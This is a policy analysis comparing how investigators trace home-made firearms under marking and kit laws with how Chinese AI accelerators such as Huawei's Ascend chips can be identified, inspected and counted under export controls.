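Forensic laboratories can sometimes restore a serial number that somebody has removed, but they cannot recover one from a gun that never had it. Restoration is much more likely to work on metal than on polymer, where it can be impossible. Researchers have made some progress with polymer, but Nicolin and colleagues note that few states have access to the new methods. Many manufacturers therefore put the number on a small metal plate in the polymer frame. According to anecdotal evidence, numbers on these plates are also harder to restore, depending on the metal, its thickness and the depth of the mark.

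For those guns, examiners look for links between seizures. The Brazilian police record each gun's materials and components, their origins, any unusual markings, and the marks the gun leaves on ammunition. If the same features turn up in two cities, the guns may share a supplier or a workshop. Marks on spent cartridges can also suggest that two shootings involved the same gun. Even misspelled or forged engravings, which are common on these rifles, can help if the same mistake recurs.

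Police learn less from a link of this kind than from a trace, because it only connects items they already have. It can lead them to a name only if one of those items was found with a suspect, a parcel or a workshop. The Brazilian police say the method has been useful for connecting seizures but give no error rate, so it is hard to judge how often two guns with similar features come from the same source, particularly when many makers buy the same popular parts.

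Schaufelbühl and colleagues note that printed guns often leave fainter marks on ammunition than conventional guns do, and sometimes none. Guns with a printed frame and factory-made working parts should be easier for examiners, because those parts leave most of the marks. Research on other traces is at an early stage. A 2023 study by Szwed and colleagues, cited by the Small Arms Survey, Instituto Sou da Paz and UNIDIR, examined the traces left by using six fully printed firearms. Six guns are enough to show what kinds of trace can occur, but far too few to establish how often an examiner would be wrong in ordinary casework.

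Investigators can often identify the design of a printed gun, and Britain's National Crime Agency and other police bodies have set up a project that includes a database of blueprints for this purpose. But a match narrows the search very little when thousands of people can download the same file. One design accounted for 46 of the 64 cases involving hybrids. The printers varied more, but a single inexpensive product line made up 52 of the 106 machines in the case reports. Owning the right kind of printer would therefore be weak evidence against a suspect by itself.

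Police learn far more when they find the place where the gun was made. Computers and phones there may contain design files and messages. Tools, leftover material and unfinished parts can carry physical traces. Schaufelbühl and colleagues observe that officers who recover only the finished gun may learn almost nothing about its manufacture. A workshop fits into a small room and needs little unusual equipment, so officers usually need a tip, a suspicious parcel or another investigation to find it.

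All these methods assume that someone has recognised the gun as home-made. Experts estimate that 20 to 40 per cent of international trace requests describe the weapon wrongly or incompletely. That estimate covers guns of every kind, so it is not an error rate for forensic examination of craft-made ones, but it does show how often identification fails before a laboratory is involved. Nicolin and colleagues say that officers often lack the training to recognise craft-made guns and false markings, and they recommend attaching good photographs to requests so that specialists can correct mistakes. If nobody corrects the mistake, a careful copy with a plausible serial number is recorded as a factory gun and left out of the count of privately made firearms.

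## What happened when laws required marks on home-made firearms

A gun made without a serial number can be given one later, and a law can also require numbers on the parts before anyone assembles them. Governments have written rules to bring unmarked guns into the records at each of four points: when the state licenses the maker, when a company sells a key part, when the finished gun first reaches a licensed dealer, and when police find it.

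A marking rule works as a natural experiment if someone measured the same thing before and after it and little else changed in between. The American rule on gun kits comes closest, although much else changed around the same time. The evidence on the other three points is mostly about whether anyone carries out the rule.

According to UNIDIR, states should ensure under the ITI that a weapon carries a mark when it is manufactured, imported, transferred from government stocks to civilians, or used by the state's own forces. A factory, an importer or a government agency is normally involved each time. When someone makes a gun at home, only the maker is involved, so a government that wants a number on the gun has to persuade the maker to mark it or wait until it passes to someone else.

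### Licensing the gunsmith

Researchers have documented traditional production of shotguns and hunting rifles in every member state of the West African bloc ECOWAS, which includes Ghana and Sierra Leone, according to Small Arms Survey, Instituto Sou da Paz and UNIDIR. The bloc's legally binding small-arms convention regulates craft production and marketing and provides for records of local producers. If gunsmiths registered and numbered their guns, police could trace a village shotgun much as they would a factory rifle.

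Few gunsmiths have reached that stage. Of the 80 states that answered Vecchioni's survey, 54 criminalise all unauthorised production, 15 have rules specifically for craft production, and 11 do not cover it in national law. Only a few African states have a licensing procedure, and they apply it unevenly and seem to issue licences rarely. Vecchioni deliberately omits the names of states from this part of her analysis, so readers cannot tell from it whether Ghana or Sierra Leone has done better. The estimate of 200,000 illegal weapons a year in Ghana suggests how much work a register there would involve. She also cites an October 2023 article by ENACT, a research programme on organised crime in Africa. The article's title says that Ghana's artisanal arms market should be regulated.

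Small Arms Survey, Instituto Sou da Paz and UNIDIR attribute part of the delay to the rules, which governments generally designed for industrial manufacturers. A smith who makes a few shotguns a month may not have a factory's engraving machine or a clerk to keep the register. He may also have no registration office nearby, and applying for a licence tells the police where he works. The Kinshasa Convention, the equivalent treaty for Central Africa, takes some account of this. It requires inventories of local manufacturers and envisages training to bring them into legal production. Vecchioni similarly argues that where gunmaking is an established livelihood, governments need to offer licences that smiths can realistically obtain or pay for other work over the long term.

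Critics can fairly say that licensing mainly attracts smiths who were never going to arm criminals, and the three organisations acknowledge that some craft-made guns leak into illegal hands even in regions that regulate the trade. Prohibition also has a poor record. Of the 80 states, 58 reported craft-made guns and 54 ban all unauthorised production, so at least 32 states with a ban reported such guns. This overlap does not prove that licensing works better, because states with a serious problem may be the ones that chose a ban.

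### Numbering the kit

The United States puts the duty on sellers. Federal law has long allowed people to make guns for their own use, and for years companies sold them "80 per cent" frames and receivers, which needed a little drilling or cutting to finish. The industry maintained that an unfinished part was not legally a firearm, so it needed no serial number and its buyer needed no background check. Some reached Brazil, where police in Rio de Janeiro seized at least 38 rifles built on such receivers between January and November 2017.

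ATF closed much of this gap with a rule covering kits and unfinished frames or receivers that a buyer can "readily" turn into a working gun or a working part. The rule took effect on 24 August 2022, according to a case summary by the Federalist Society, a conservative legal association. Sellers must obtain a federal licence, ensure that the products have serial numbers, check buyers' backgrounds and record each sale, according to Network for Public Health Law's *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. WHYY's *Supreme Court upholds Biden rule requiring serial numbers and background checks* adds that they must verify that buyers are at least 21. Because sellers record the sale before the buyer builds the gun, police who later find the gun can trace the number on its frame to the person who bought the kit.

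Owners and sellers sued, arguing that ATF's rule went beyond what the Gun Control Act of 1968 allowed. A district court in Texas struck down the whole rule, and an appeals court agreed that its two central provisions exceeded the Act. The Supreme Court reversed the appeals court's judgment 7–2 in Bondi v. VanDerStok on 26 March 2025.

The case depended on two definitions in the Act, which counts as a firearm both a weapon that fires a projectile by means of an explosive, or can readily be converted to do so, and the frame or receiver of such a weapon. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, began with Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit, which contained all the parts of a pistol. A novice could finish it in about twenty minutes with ordinary tools. Gorsuch observed that people often use the name of a finished object for one that still needs assembly, such as a flat-pack table. The Act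 also counts a starter gun as a weapon, even though its owner must alter it before it can fire a bullet. He reasoned that a kit that takes no more work than that could be a weapon too, and he applied similar reasoning to frames that need only minor work. Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, thought that Congress had meant only finished frames and receivers.

The ruling is narrower than the vote suggests, because the challengers had attacked the rule as a whole and the majority needed to find only that the Act covered some of the products in question. Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) describes the holding in those terms, and Howe, in *Supreme Court upholds regulation on “ghost guns”*, notes that sellers of particular products could still bring their own challenges. A kit that takes special tools or real expertise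 may fall outside the rule. A seller could therefore avoid the rule by leaving more of the work to the buyer, although each extra hour of work will also put off some customers.

### The rule's status in October 2026

The Supreme Court had ruled on what the Act allows without addressing the Constitution. On 17 August 2026 Judge Reed O'Connor, who had struck down the rule before, held that the rule violated the Second Amendment right to keep and bear arms. The Daily Record's *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, judge rules* (2026) reports that he also found it too vague to satisfy the Fifth Amendment.

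The judge's order bars ATF from enforcing two provisions against Defense Distributed, which sells gun-making products, and against current and future members of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. It applies to four of the company's products, including an unfinished receiver and a build kit, according to Josh C in *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era ‘Ghost Gun’ Rule Unconstitutional*. The rule remains in force for everyone else, but because the order covers future members, a customer may be able to come under it by joining the group.

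California and the Giffords Law Center, a gun-control organisation, also challenged the rule, arguing that it left too many parts uncovered. A lower court struck down part of it, but on 21 August an appeals court vacated that decision because neither plaintiff had standing to sue (Clough, 2026, *9th Circ. Tosses Calif. Ghost Gun Suit Over Standing*).

The Trump administration has so far kept the rule. The Western Journal's *Trump DOJ Keeps Biden-Era Gun Rule* quotes an email from a Justice Department lawyer saying that the government had decided to keep the rule's definition of a frame or receiver. Kostas Moros of the Second Amendment Foundation criticized the decision, pointing out that any administration was free to scrap the rule because Congress had not passed it. This is also a weakness of the rule as a tracing measure, because a kit's serial number may have to remain useful for decades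 and the duty to apply one could disappear after an election.

### The hobbyist's objection

NRA-ILA (2026), the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, welcomed O'Connor's decision as a narrow but important win and called private gunmaking by law-abiding people a longstanding tradition. O'Connor wrote that people commonly made their own guns in early America and that the rule restricted access to the parts they need to do so. Everytown Law, which litigates for gun control, replied that the Second Amendment does not give anyone a right to buy or sell an untraceable kit without a background check.

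The two sides are partly arguing about different acts. The federal rule lets people build guns but regulates the sale of the parts they build them from. In practice, a hobbyist who can pass the background check only has to visit a dealer and have a serial number on the frame. But some hobbyists object to the record itself because they don't want the authorities to be able to find out who owns the gun, and no tracing rule can accommodate that objection.

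Delaware went further than the federal government by requiring serial numbers on guns people make themselves. Judge Maryellen Noreika held that the state's ban on unfinished frames and receivers violated the Second Amendment because a gun cannot work without such a part. Daily Caller News Foundation's *Gun-Rights Group Asks Judge To Stick With Ruling That Tossed ‘Ghost Gun’ Ban* reports that the state asked her to reconsider, arguing that numbering a gun is at most an incidental burden on its owner. If higher courts adopt her reasoning, legislators will find it much harder to regulate people who make guns without buying a kit.

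### What the figures show after 2022

A successful rule would first reduce the number of new unmarked guns. Police figures are slow to reflect this because officers recover guns from the whole stock, including those built from older kits. Suppose 300,000 unmarked guns were in circulation and people were adding 100,000 a year. If a rule halved the additions, the stock would still grow to 350,000 after a year, assuming few guns were lost or destroyed, and seizures would probably rise too.

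The official figures fit this pattern, but they also fit a rule that had no effect. ATF's January 2025 trafficking assessment counts 27,490 suspected privately made firearms that police recovered and traced in 2023, the first full year under the rule. ATF's earlier series had 19,344 for 2021. The two series count somewhat differently, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no sign of an early fall.

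At about the same time, California, Delaware and other states passed their own laws on unnumbered guns. Los Angeles sued Polymer80, a major supplier, which agreed in 2023 to stop selling unnumbered kits in California and, with its founders, to pay $5 million. Either the state laws or the loss of this supplier could explain a later fall in seizures. Crime also fell, and the FBI estimated that murders dropped by about 12 per cent in 2023. Police pick up fewer guns of every kind when there are fewer shootings, so the count of home-made guns could fall for that reason alone.

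The share of home-made guns among all recovered guns would be a better measure than their number, because it allows for changes in crime. Researchers could also compare states that already had strict laws in 2022 with states that had none. The federal rule changed much more in the states without laws, so if it worked, the share should have fallen more there. The comparison would be imperfect because people carry kits and guns across state lines.

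European experience suggests such movement matters. Some EU countries let people without a licence buy frames and receivers, but illegal assembly from these parts tends to be found in countries that forbid such purchases. In its contribution to Vecchioni's report, the EU police agency Europol describes the same pattern for blank-firing pistols. Some countries allow them to be sold freely, but converted ones have mostly appeared in the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom, where the rules are strict. Europol does not claim that lax rules in one country cause the seizures in another, but a parts rule covers only sellers within its jurisdiction.

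Gun groups challenging the American rule also argued that criminals mostly use ordinary firearms, WHYY reports. This is true, and it limits how much the rule could reduce gun crime. It is a weaker argument against numbering kits, because the numbers are meant to let police trace the home-made guns they find. The rule also places its duties on companies, which have premises and licences to lose, rather than relying on criminals to comply. A seller who obeys the law will not supply a kit to a buyer who fails the background check.

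### At the dealer's counter

Many unmarked guns were already in people's homes when the 2022 regulation took effect, and their owners did not have to do anything. The regulation applies to such a gun only if the owner sells it to a federally licensed business, or pawns or leaves it there. The business must then mark the gun within seven days, or before passing it on if that is sooner. The serial number begins with a shortened form of the business's licence number. A gunsmith who repairs a gun and returns it to its owner the same day does not have to mark it.

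If someone builds a pistol in 2019 and pawns it in 2026, the pawnbroker engraves a number on it and records the pistol and the customer's name. If the shop sells the pistol and thieves later steal it from the buyer, police who recover it can use the number to find the shop, whose records identify both the buyer and the person who pawned it. Who made the pistol and what happened to it before 2026 remain unknown. A dealer's mark makes a gun traceable only from the date it was marked, but that is still much better than having no history at all.

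The objection that only the law-abiding will comply is strongest here. Someone who built a pistol for use in crime is unlikely to take it to a dealer who will record their name. In states that allow private sales without a dealer, even an honest owner can sell the gun unmarked. The rule's supporters can answer that thieves and traffickers get many of their guns from people who bought them lawfully. That answer is sound for guns that reach a dealer before a criminal gets them, but not for guns that criminals make themselves or get directly from the maker.

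O'Connor's order did not name the provision on dealer marking, so that duty survived the August ruling. Its effect is difficult to measure. A count of the guns dealers had marked would show how many owners had parted with one, but no one knows how many kept theirs. The number of crime-gun traces that succeeded because of a dealer's mark would be more useful. ATF should be able to recognise these marks from the licence number at the start of the serial.

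### When police find the gun

Marking on discovery is the only one of the four measures that does not need a maker, seller or owner to cooperate. When states find an illicit small arm on their territory, paragraph 9 of the ITI commits them to uniquely mark and record it, or destroy it, as soon as possible, and to store it securely until then. The commitment covers home-made guns wherever the law requires a licence to make them.

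Police can't use the mark to trace where the gun came from, so it is useful mainly if the gun later goes missing from custody. Officers sometimes sell seized weapons, and thieves break into evidence stores. If a pistol that police numbered in 2024 turns up at a shooting in 2026, investigators know which store it went missing from. The number also stops two agencies from counting the same pistol as two seizures.

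Destroying a seized gun removes the risk of a leak, and is usually sensible for a crude single-shot pistol. But police who melt down a gun before examining it lose evidence that could link it to a workshop or to other seizures. Interpol's Firearms Recovery Protocol, which Vecchioni describes, sets out steps for collecting information from a seized weapon. Police can follow it before destroying the gun.

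Implementation has lagged behind these commitments. UNIDIR compared the outcomes of five UN meetings held between 2008 and 2016 and found that two called for comprehensive record-keeping that included seized weapons. Recurring problems included missing marks and difficulty maintaining or consulting records. UNIDIR concluded from this repetition that the ITI remained difficult to put into practice. The comparison covers what diplomats repeatedly asked for and does not measure how many seized guns police had marked.

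### Files, printers and the move away from kits

If kits become harder to buy, people may print or mill the frame instead. WHYY reports that police believe the ghost gun used to kill the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare in Manhattan in December 2024 came from a 3D printer rather than a kit. Printing a frame takes plastic and a digital file, and shops don't have to put serial numbers on the plastic they sell. Milling machines cost more than printers and appear in fewer cases, but authorities in the Caribbean seized several dozen milled receivers for AR-15-type rifles in 2023.

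One prominent killing does not show that the American rule caused people to switch from kits to printed guns. Printers were becoming cheaper and the designs more reliable before 2022, so printed guns would probably have spread anyway. Printing a frame also takes more time and skill than finishing a kit, which a novice can do in twenty minutes, so some would-be kit buyers will give up. If printed frames increased faster where kits had become hard to obtain than where they had not, that would be evidence of switching. Police would have to record the two types separately to detect this difference.

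Some legislators have targeted design files. The Australian state of New South Wales, for example, made it a crime to possess blueprints for small arms. Vecchioni nevertheless names Australia among the places where printed weapons are spreading among enthusiasts and unauthorised users. Without a count from before the law, or from a similar state without such a law, nobody can say whether it slowed the spread. Such a law can give police grounds to act before anyone prints a gun, but it does not add marked guns to the records.

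California has combined the two approaches. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1263, which extends the state's rules against helping others to make guns unlawfully, including by distributing digital manufacturing code. He also signed SB 704, which will require people to buy gun barrels in person through a licensed dealer from July 2027. The barrel law is more relevant to tracing, because many printed guns in the United States still use a factory barrel, which need not carry a number. Dealers' sales records would give investigators a list of buyers, but they would be less useful for linking a particular barrel to its buyer unless the barrel also carried a number.

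## What marks and records Chinese AI chips carry, compared with home-made firearms

Legislators have struggled to get serial numbers onto home-made guns, but the Chinese company Huawei gives its Ascend AI chips several identifiers, although no international rule requires any. Two Chinese competitors, Alibaba and Moore Threads, also number their chips. A foreign investigator who found one of these chips could read its number, but would have to ask the maker or the Chinese government for its history.

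### Numbers on the card and in the silicon

Some Ascend chips come on cards that plug into an ordinary server. Huawei's *Atlas 300I Inference Card User Guide (Model 3010)*, which covers an older product, includes sample output from npu-smi, the program administrators use to check the hardware. One sample lists two cards, each with a 16-character serial number and four chips. The serial number belongs to the card, so a list of serial numbers from that server would have two entries for eight chips.

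The chips also have their own identifiers. In Huawei's *训练及推理前NPU环境检查文件*, a guide to the checks an operator makes before running a model, querying one chip returns a "VDie ID" and an "NDie ID", each 40 hexadecimal digits long. Querying the whole unit returns hardware codes but no serial number. Huawei's *Real-Time Device Status*, a manual for another diagnostic tool, lists a serial number only for standard cards, but a die ID for chips on both standard cards and training servers.

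The sample chip apparently has two die IDs because its package contains two kinds of die. If all eight accelerators in the sample machine are built the same way, they have sixteen die IDs, and an inspector who counted those IDs would get twice the true number of packages. Counting card serial numbers on the older product would give a quarter of the true number. To count packages, an inspector therefore needs to know, for each model, how many identifiers of each type correspond to one package.

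Huawei has kept die IDs in its newer Ascend 950 generation. *Interface List*, the programmers' documentation for the Atlas 350 card, includes functions for reading a die ID and an electronic label, which Huawei's software file *dcmi interface api v2* (2026) also declares. *Interface List* also includes functions for "attestation" evidence and an attestation certificate. Attestation normally means that a device signs a statement about itself with a secret key and the certificate lets someone else check the signature, which makes a signed identifier much harder to fake than a printed label.

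Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, calls its accelerators PPUs. According to Alibaba Cloud's *设备管理工具PPU-SMI (v2.1)*, an administrator can select a device by its board serial number or by a UUID, a long identifier meant to be unique. Alibaba Cloud recommends the UUID because several PPUs on one card share the same serial number. The sample listing in Alibaba Cloud's *PPU-SMI (v1.4)* also identifies a device by UUID. Moore Threads' *User manual* describes a tool that lists every graphics processor's UUID and can display a product serial number, though some devices return "N/A" for fields they do not support. A UUID is useful for tracing only if it stays with the chip for life, which an inspector would have to confirm for each model.

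Reading these numbers usually requires the owner's cooperation. Virtual machines and containers are the usual ways of dividing a server among customers, and users inside either one cannot read an Atlas 300I card's serial number. Huawei also restricts some details to users with full administrator rights. A customer who rents time on an Ascend chip over the internet may therefore be unable to identify it.

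Serial numbers can sometimes help an outsider who has no access to the maker's list. In another sample from the Huawei card guide, the two cards' numbers differ only in the last four digits, 1937 and 2408, so the ending is probably a running count within a batch. During the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated German tank production from numbers of this kind. If numbering starts at 1 and has no gaps, the usual estimate is:

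total made = highest number seen + (highest number seen ÷ items seen) − 1

Someone who saw 20 cards from a batch, the highest numbered 9,500, would estimate that the batch contained 9,974. The method assumes that the cards are a random sample, but cards that turn up abroad are not. A maker can also defeat it by skipping numbers or assigning them at random.

### China's list of approved chips

On 26 May 2026, two Chinese agencies that evaluate information security and secrecy published the country's first "secure and reliable" list for AI training and inference chips. *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List* (Li, 2026) reports that the list includes nine chips from seven makers. Huawei's Ascend 310 and 910 and Alibaba's Zhenwu M530 and M890 received Level I certification. Biren, Hygon, Iluvatar Corex, MetaX and Moore Threads each have one chip listed. Certification lasts three years and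 allows a product into critical sectors of the economy. The programme already covered computers, servers, operating systems and databases.

The agencies certify chip models, and the announcement, as Li describes it, doesn't require makers to register individual chips, declare how many they have made or name the buyers. Similarly, when a police force approves a pistol model for its officers, its purchasing department learns what it may buy, but not how many of those pistols exist.

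The list also omits Cambricon, which Li calls China's leading developer of AI processors, as well as Enflame and Baidu's chip unit, Kunlunxin. An outsider who used the list to decide whose chips to count would therefore miss three well-known companies. The programme could still generate useful records indirectly, because buyers in critical sectors presumably keep purchase files that Chinese authorities can request, though no foreign government has a similar right.

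### What American export controls attach to

The United States has the most extensive outside records of AI chips in China, and they come from export licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency, requires licences for certain products, including advanced processors since 2022 and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) since December 2024. It also restricts sales to companies on its Entity List, including Huawei, Huawei's design unit HiSilicon, and the Chinese chip manufacturer SMIC. Since 2020, its rules have also applied to firms in any country that use American technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei.

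Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) notes that in January 2026 BIS began to consider sales of some advanced chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, case by case. Each licence application creates a record, because the exporter has to tell BIS how many chips it wants to send and to whom. When SMIC makes an Ascend chip and Huawei sells it to a Chinese data centre, nobody submits anything to BIS. The same data centre could therefore have both kinds of chip, with only the H200s appearing in American files.

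Records are limited even for exported chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that licence applications and export filings give BIS the quantities and end users. These figures are cumulative shipments, so they do not show what is at a site today. BIS's general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Only data centres that BIS has approved as "validated end users" must keep such logs and report twice a year.

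The United States claims legal authority over some Chinese-made chips. The Congressional Research Service reports that in May 2025 BIS judged that Huawei had developed its Ascend chips in violation of US controls, and warned that using them would also be a violation. BIS based the warning on General Prohibition 10, which, according to Fudan University, bars people from taking part in a transaction involving a controlled item if they know, or have reason to know, of a violation involving that item. A cloud company in a third country that installs Ascend servers therefore risks US penalties.

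The guidance may deter buyers, but it does not produce a list of chips, just as classing unlicensed guns as illicit does not show where they are. It may even reduce what outsiders can find out, since a foreign company that buys Ascend chips despite the guidance has a good reason to keep the purchase quiet.

Proposed American tracking rules would leave the same gap. In May 2025, members of the Senate and the House introduced similar bills, both called the Chip Security Act, that would require controlled chips to have a way to verify their location. One method times a chip's reply to a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must come from a chip less than 300 kilometres away. In March 2026, Fudan University still treated the requirement as a possible future condition. In September, Avellar and Grunewald classed reply-time checks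 as a method that export enforcement did not yet use. Whether or not the bills pass, BIS can attach such a condition only to chips that require its permission to export.

### Objections to foreign tracking

The Fudan analysis is also fairly typical of Chinese criticism of such monitoring. It mainly criticises a draft US rule on AI chip exports that the Trump administration withdrew in March 2026. It argues that location checks would bring foreign data centres within reach of US regulators. It also argues that inspections by American officials would challenge the host country's judicial sovereignty and data security, and that its data centres would become a kind of US "enclave". The analysis comes from a university, so it is not an official statement of Beijing's position.

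Most examples used in the sovereignty argument are buyers of American chips in Europe, Asia and the Gulf, who at least chose to buy from a country that attaches conditions. China made no such choice about chips that its own companies design and build, so the argument is stronger there. The objection is to foreign control of the information, and identifiers themselves do not seem to be the problem. Huawei includes attestation functions in the Atlas 350 and presumably controls the keys behind them.

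Hobbyists who build guns make a similar complaint when they refuse to tell the authorities what they own. A government can overrule them by passing a law, but no foreign government can do that to China. Access to Chinese chipmakers' records would therefore have to come from an agreement that Beijing had some reason to sign.

### Point by point

| | Home-made firearms | Domestic Chinese AI chips |
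|---|---|---|
| Number of makers | Unknown | At least ten known designers, who depend on a few advanced factories |
| Cost of entry | A printer, or a kit and ordinary tools | Billions of dollars for an advanced factory |
| Visibility of the factory | Fits into a small room | A large site with specialised equipment |
| The state's attitude | Usually wants to license, record or ban production | Finances the industry and certifies its products |
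| Mark | Usually none | Card serial numbers, die IDs or UUIDs |
| Records | Usually none | Probably extensive, but closed to foreigners |

Someone who finds a home-made firearm or a Huawei Ascend chip cannot learn its history, but for nearly opposite reasons. A home gunmaker hides from a government that would like a record, while Huawei operates in full view of the Chinese government, which has pursued a world-leading chip industry as official policy since 2014. If a complete record of Ascend production exists, Huawei or the Chinese state has it and can decline to share it.

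The claim that Beijing has such a record is an inference. The makers surely know what they have shipped, since they need that information for billing and repairs. But the certification list is not evidence of a central register of chips, and the government may have only a rough idea of what private data centres contain. An agreement that relied on China's declaration might first require China to count its chips.

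Chips are easier to count because few factories make them, but each omission is also more serious. Police who overlook a workshop like the one in Ecuador miss a few hundred guns a year, whereas an estimate that leaves out one chip production line could be wrong by tens of thousands of accelerators. Chips may also become harder to count. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) warns that chip manufacturing is becoming less concentrated, so governments have limited time to use that concentration to monitor AI hardware.

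### The kit, the artisan and the arsenal

Some Chinese accelerators resemble kit guns, because a Chinese company finished them with dies or memory from abroad. Taiwan's TSMC made the original Ascend 910, while SMIC made the later 910B. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* compares photographs of the silicon and finds the 910B's die considerably larger. A laboratory that opened the package could therefore tell the two apart without a serial number, much as investigators in Kobane identified the model of rifles with milled-off serial numbers.

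The foreign supplier of a die or a memory stack has a sales record, as the seller of an American gun kit now does, though the record may name an intermediary. The kit comparison best fits the older part of China's stock. It does not fit a chip made entirely from Chinese parts, because no foreign supplier has a record of selling them.

Like Huawei, licensed village gunsmiths are lawful and known to the authorities. But Huawei can identify every die it sells, so it doesn't need the help with marking and ledgers that many gunsmiths do. Smaller chip designers are slightly more like gunsmiths because a new one can start up without building a factory, though each still needs time on a manufacturer's production line.

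Chinese AI chips most closely resemble firearms from a state arsenal. French police learned where the Paris rifles had gone because Serbia's interior ministry and the Zastava factory cooperated. If they had refused, the police would have had rifles with valid serial numbers but no record of where they had gone. Conflict Armament Research was in that position when the US Army did not answer its request, and a foreign inspector with an Ascend chip would be too.

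The arsenal comparison is also limited because an arsenal mostly supplies its own government, while Chinese chip companies sell to commercial customers, who may rent the chips out, resell them or move them between sites. Even a helpful manufacturer might be able to name only the first buyer, just as tracing of Zastava's weapons ended at the depots. Old records matter less for chips, though, because an accelerator is usually obsolete within ten years, well within the ITI's retention periods.

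### Recording chips at the factory

Governments try to record guns at four points, and the counterparts for chips are the factory, the supply of memory, export or repair, and inspection.

The factory could supply the most complete record. Chipmakers normally write die IDs into the silicon during testing, so they could list every working die before it leaves the factory. The packaging plant would then have to record which dies went into which package, because some dies fail later and some packages contain more than one. Unlike a village gunsmith, a chipmaker would need little new equipment to do this.

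The factory would need a reason to show the list to anyone. The list would also reveal the share of dies that work, which is commercially valuable and would help an adversary judge how well the production process is going. If Chinese officials collected the lists and gave foreigners only a total, the share would be easier to keep secret, but outsiders would be relying on the party whose declaration they wanted to check.

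### Recording the memory

Memory suppliers are like the companies that sell gun kits. Few companies can make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and their sales figures show the maximum number of accelerators that could be built. If a maker bought 800,000 stacks and used eight in each package, it could finish at most 100,000 packages. The supplier would not know which accelerator each stack went into, but a stock account requires only the total.

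Foreign sales records cover a limited period. The Congressional Research Service notes that when BIS imposed China-wide controls on HBM in December 2024, it extended them to South Korean firms operating in China. Purchases made before then should appear in the foreign suppliers' records. Later purchases may have gone through smugglers or come from Chinese memory makers, whose records are as closed to foreigners as Huawei's. Gun owners leave a similar gap in sales records when they print a frame instead of buying a kit, although developing HBM is far harder.

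The Atlas 350's *Interface List* includes a function for HBM product information, so an inspector might be able to learn about the memory from a finished card. If the function identifies the manufacturer, a sample of cards would show roughly what share of the memory came from abroad, and so how much of the production a foreign supplier's records could confirm.

### Recording chips at export or repair

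Chinese chips could be recorded at a border or a repair centre, much as home-made firearms can be recorded at a gun dealer. A country that imports Ascend servers could require the importer to register the card serial numbers and die IDs, and a service company could record them whenever it replaces a faulty card. The hardware already has these numbers, so no one would have to mark it.

Such a register would miss every chip that stays in China and never goes to an outside repairer, probably most of them. American dealers likewise don't record home-made guns that never leave their owners' hands. Import records would still improve a count of China's chips, because those that have left the country should be subtracted. Some importing governments would hesitate to share these records while BIS treats the use of Ascend chips as a violation, because the register would also be a list of companies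 to penalise.

### Recording chips during an inspection

Inspectors at a Chinese data centre could record the chips they find, as police should do with illicit guns. For exported chips, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the company submit a list of serial numbers and a map of the racks in advance, and that inspectors then check a random sample. If one entry in twenty were false, a sample of 60 would include at least one false entry about 95 per cent of the time.

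They also point out that inspectors can confirm that the right chips are present only if they have a record of which ones should be there. BIS's filings provide at least part of that record for American chips. For Ascend chips, inspectors would have to create it on their first visit. As with an old pistol that a dealer marks, the record would begin that day, and later visits could show which chips had arrived or gone missing since.

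Labels alone are poor evidence. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. In the alleged scheme, according to Avellar and Grunewald, non-working replica servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers replaced equipment already sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the equipment works and to look for signs of label tampering.

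A die ID read from a working chip would be harder to fake than a sticker, but the owner can alter the software that displays it, because that software runs on the owner's computer. A signature from the chip would solve that problem if the inspector trusted whoever issued the keys. The maker would probably issue the keys for a domestic chip, and it has to obey the government under inspection. Ansari argues that hardware checks between states should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspections do, because no chip can be completely secure against a state. That standard is more realistic, but it applies only to chips in buildings that inspectors know about and can enter.

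## How many AI chips China makes, and why the estimates differ

A foreign government needs a figure for China's total production of AI chips, because inspectors can count only the chips in the data centres they enter. China's chipmakers don't share their production lists, so outsiders estimate the total. Their estimates of Huawei's production in 2025 range from at most 200,000 AI chips to about 800,000.

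Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, gave the low figure in June 2025 as a ceiling. McGuire describes it as the department's figure for all of China in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, and compares it with a figure of 300,000 to 400,000 from people familiar with Huawei's plans. The high figure comes from *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an article by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

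Analysts can estimate China's AI chip production from factory capacity, the supply of the scarcest part, or customers' spending and orders.

### Starting from the factory

The first method multiplies three quantities:

good dies = wafers × dies per wafer × yield

Yield is the share of dies that work. To estimate the number of finished accelerators, the analyst divides the number of working dies by the number in each package and allows for packages that fail during assembly.

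Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contains two processor dies, each about 665 square millimetres according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power. Roughly 80 dies of that size fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer, so a factory that used 5,000 wafers a month for them would print 4.8 million dies a year. The number of finished chips would then depend on the yield, or the share of dies that work, and SMIC's yields are among the things outsiders know least about. Huawei could build 480,000 910Cs a year if one die in five worked, and 1.2 million if half did.

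Yield also falls steeply as dies get larger, because a bigger die is more likely to contain a defect. In Epoch AI's illustration, a process that yields 70 per cent on a small phone chip would yield 12 per cent on an 800-square-millimetre die. By the same calculation, the yield would be about 18 per cent for the 910C's dies and 35 per cent for the roughly 400-square-millimetre dies of its successor, the Ascend 950. A wafer would supply around 14 good dies for the 910C or 50 for the 950. An analyst who applied last year's figure for the 910C to the 950 would therefore underestimate the number of good dies by a factor of more than three, even with an exact count of wafers.

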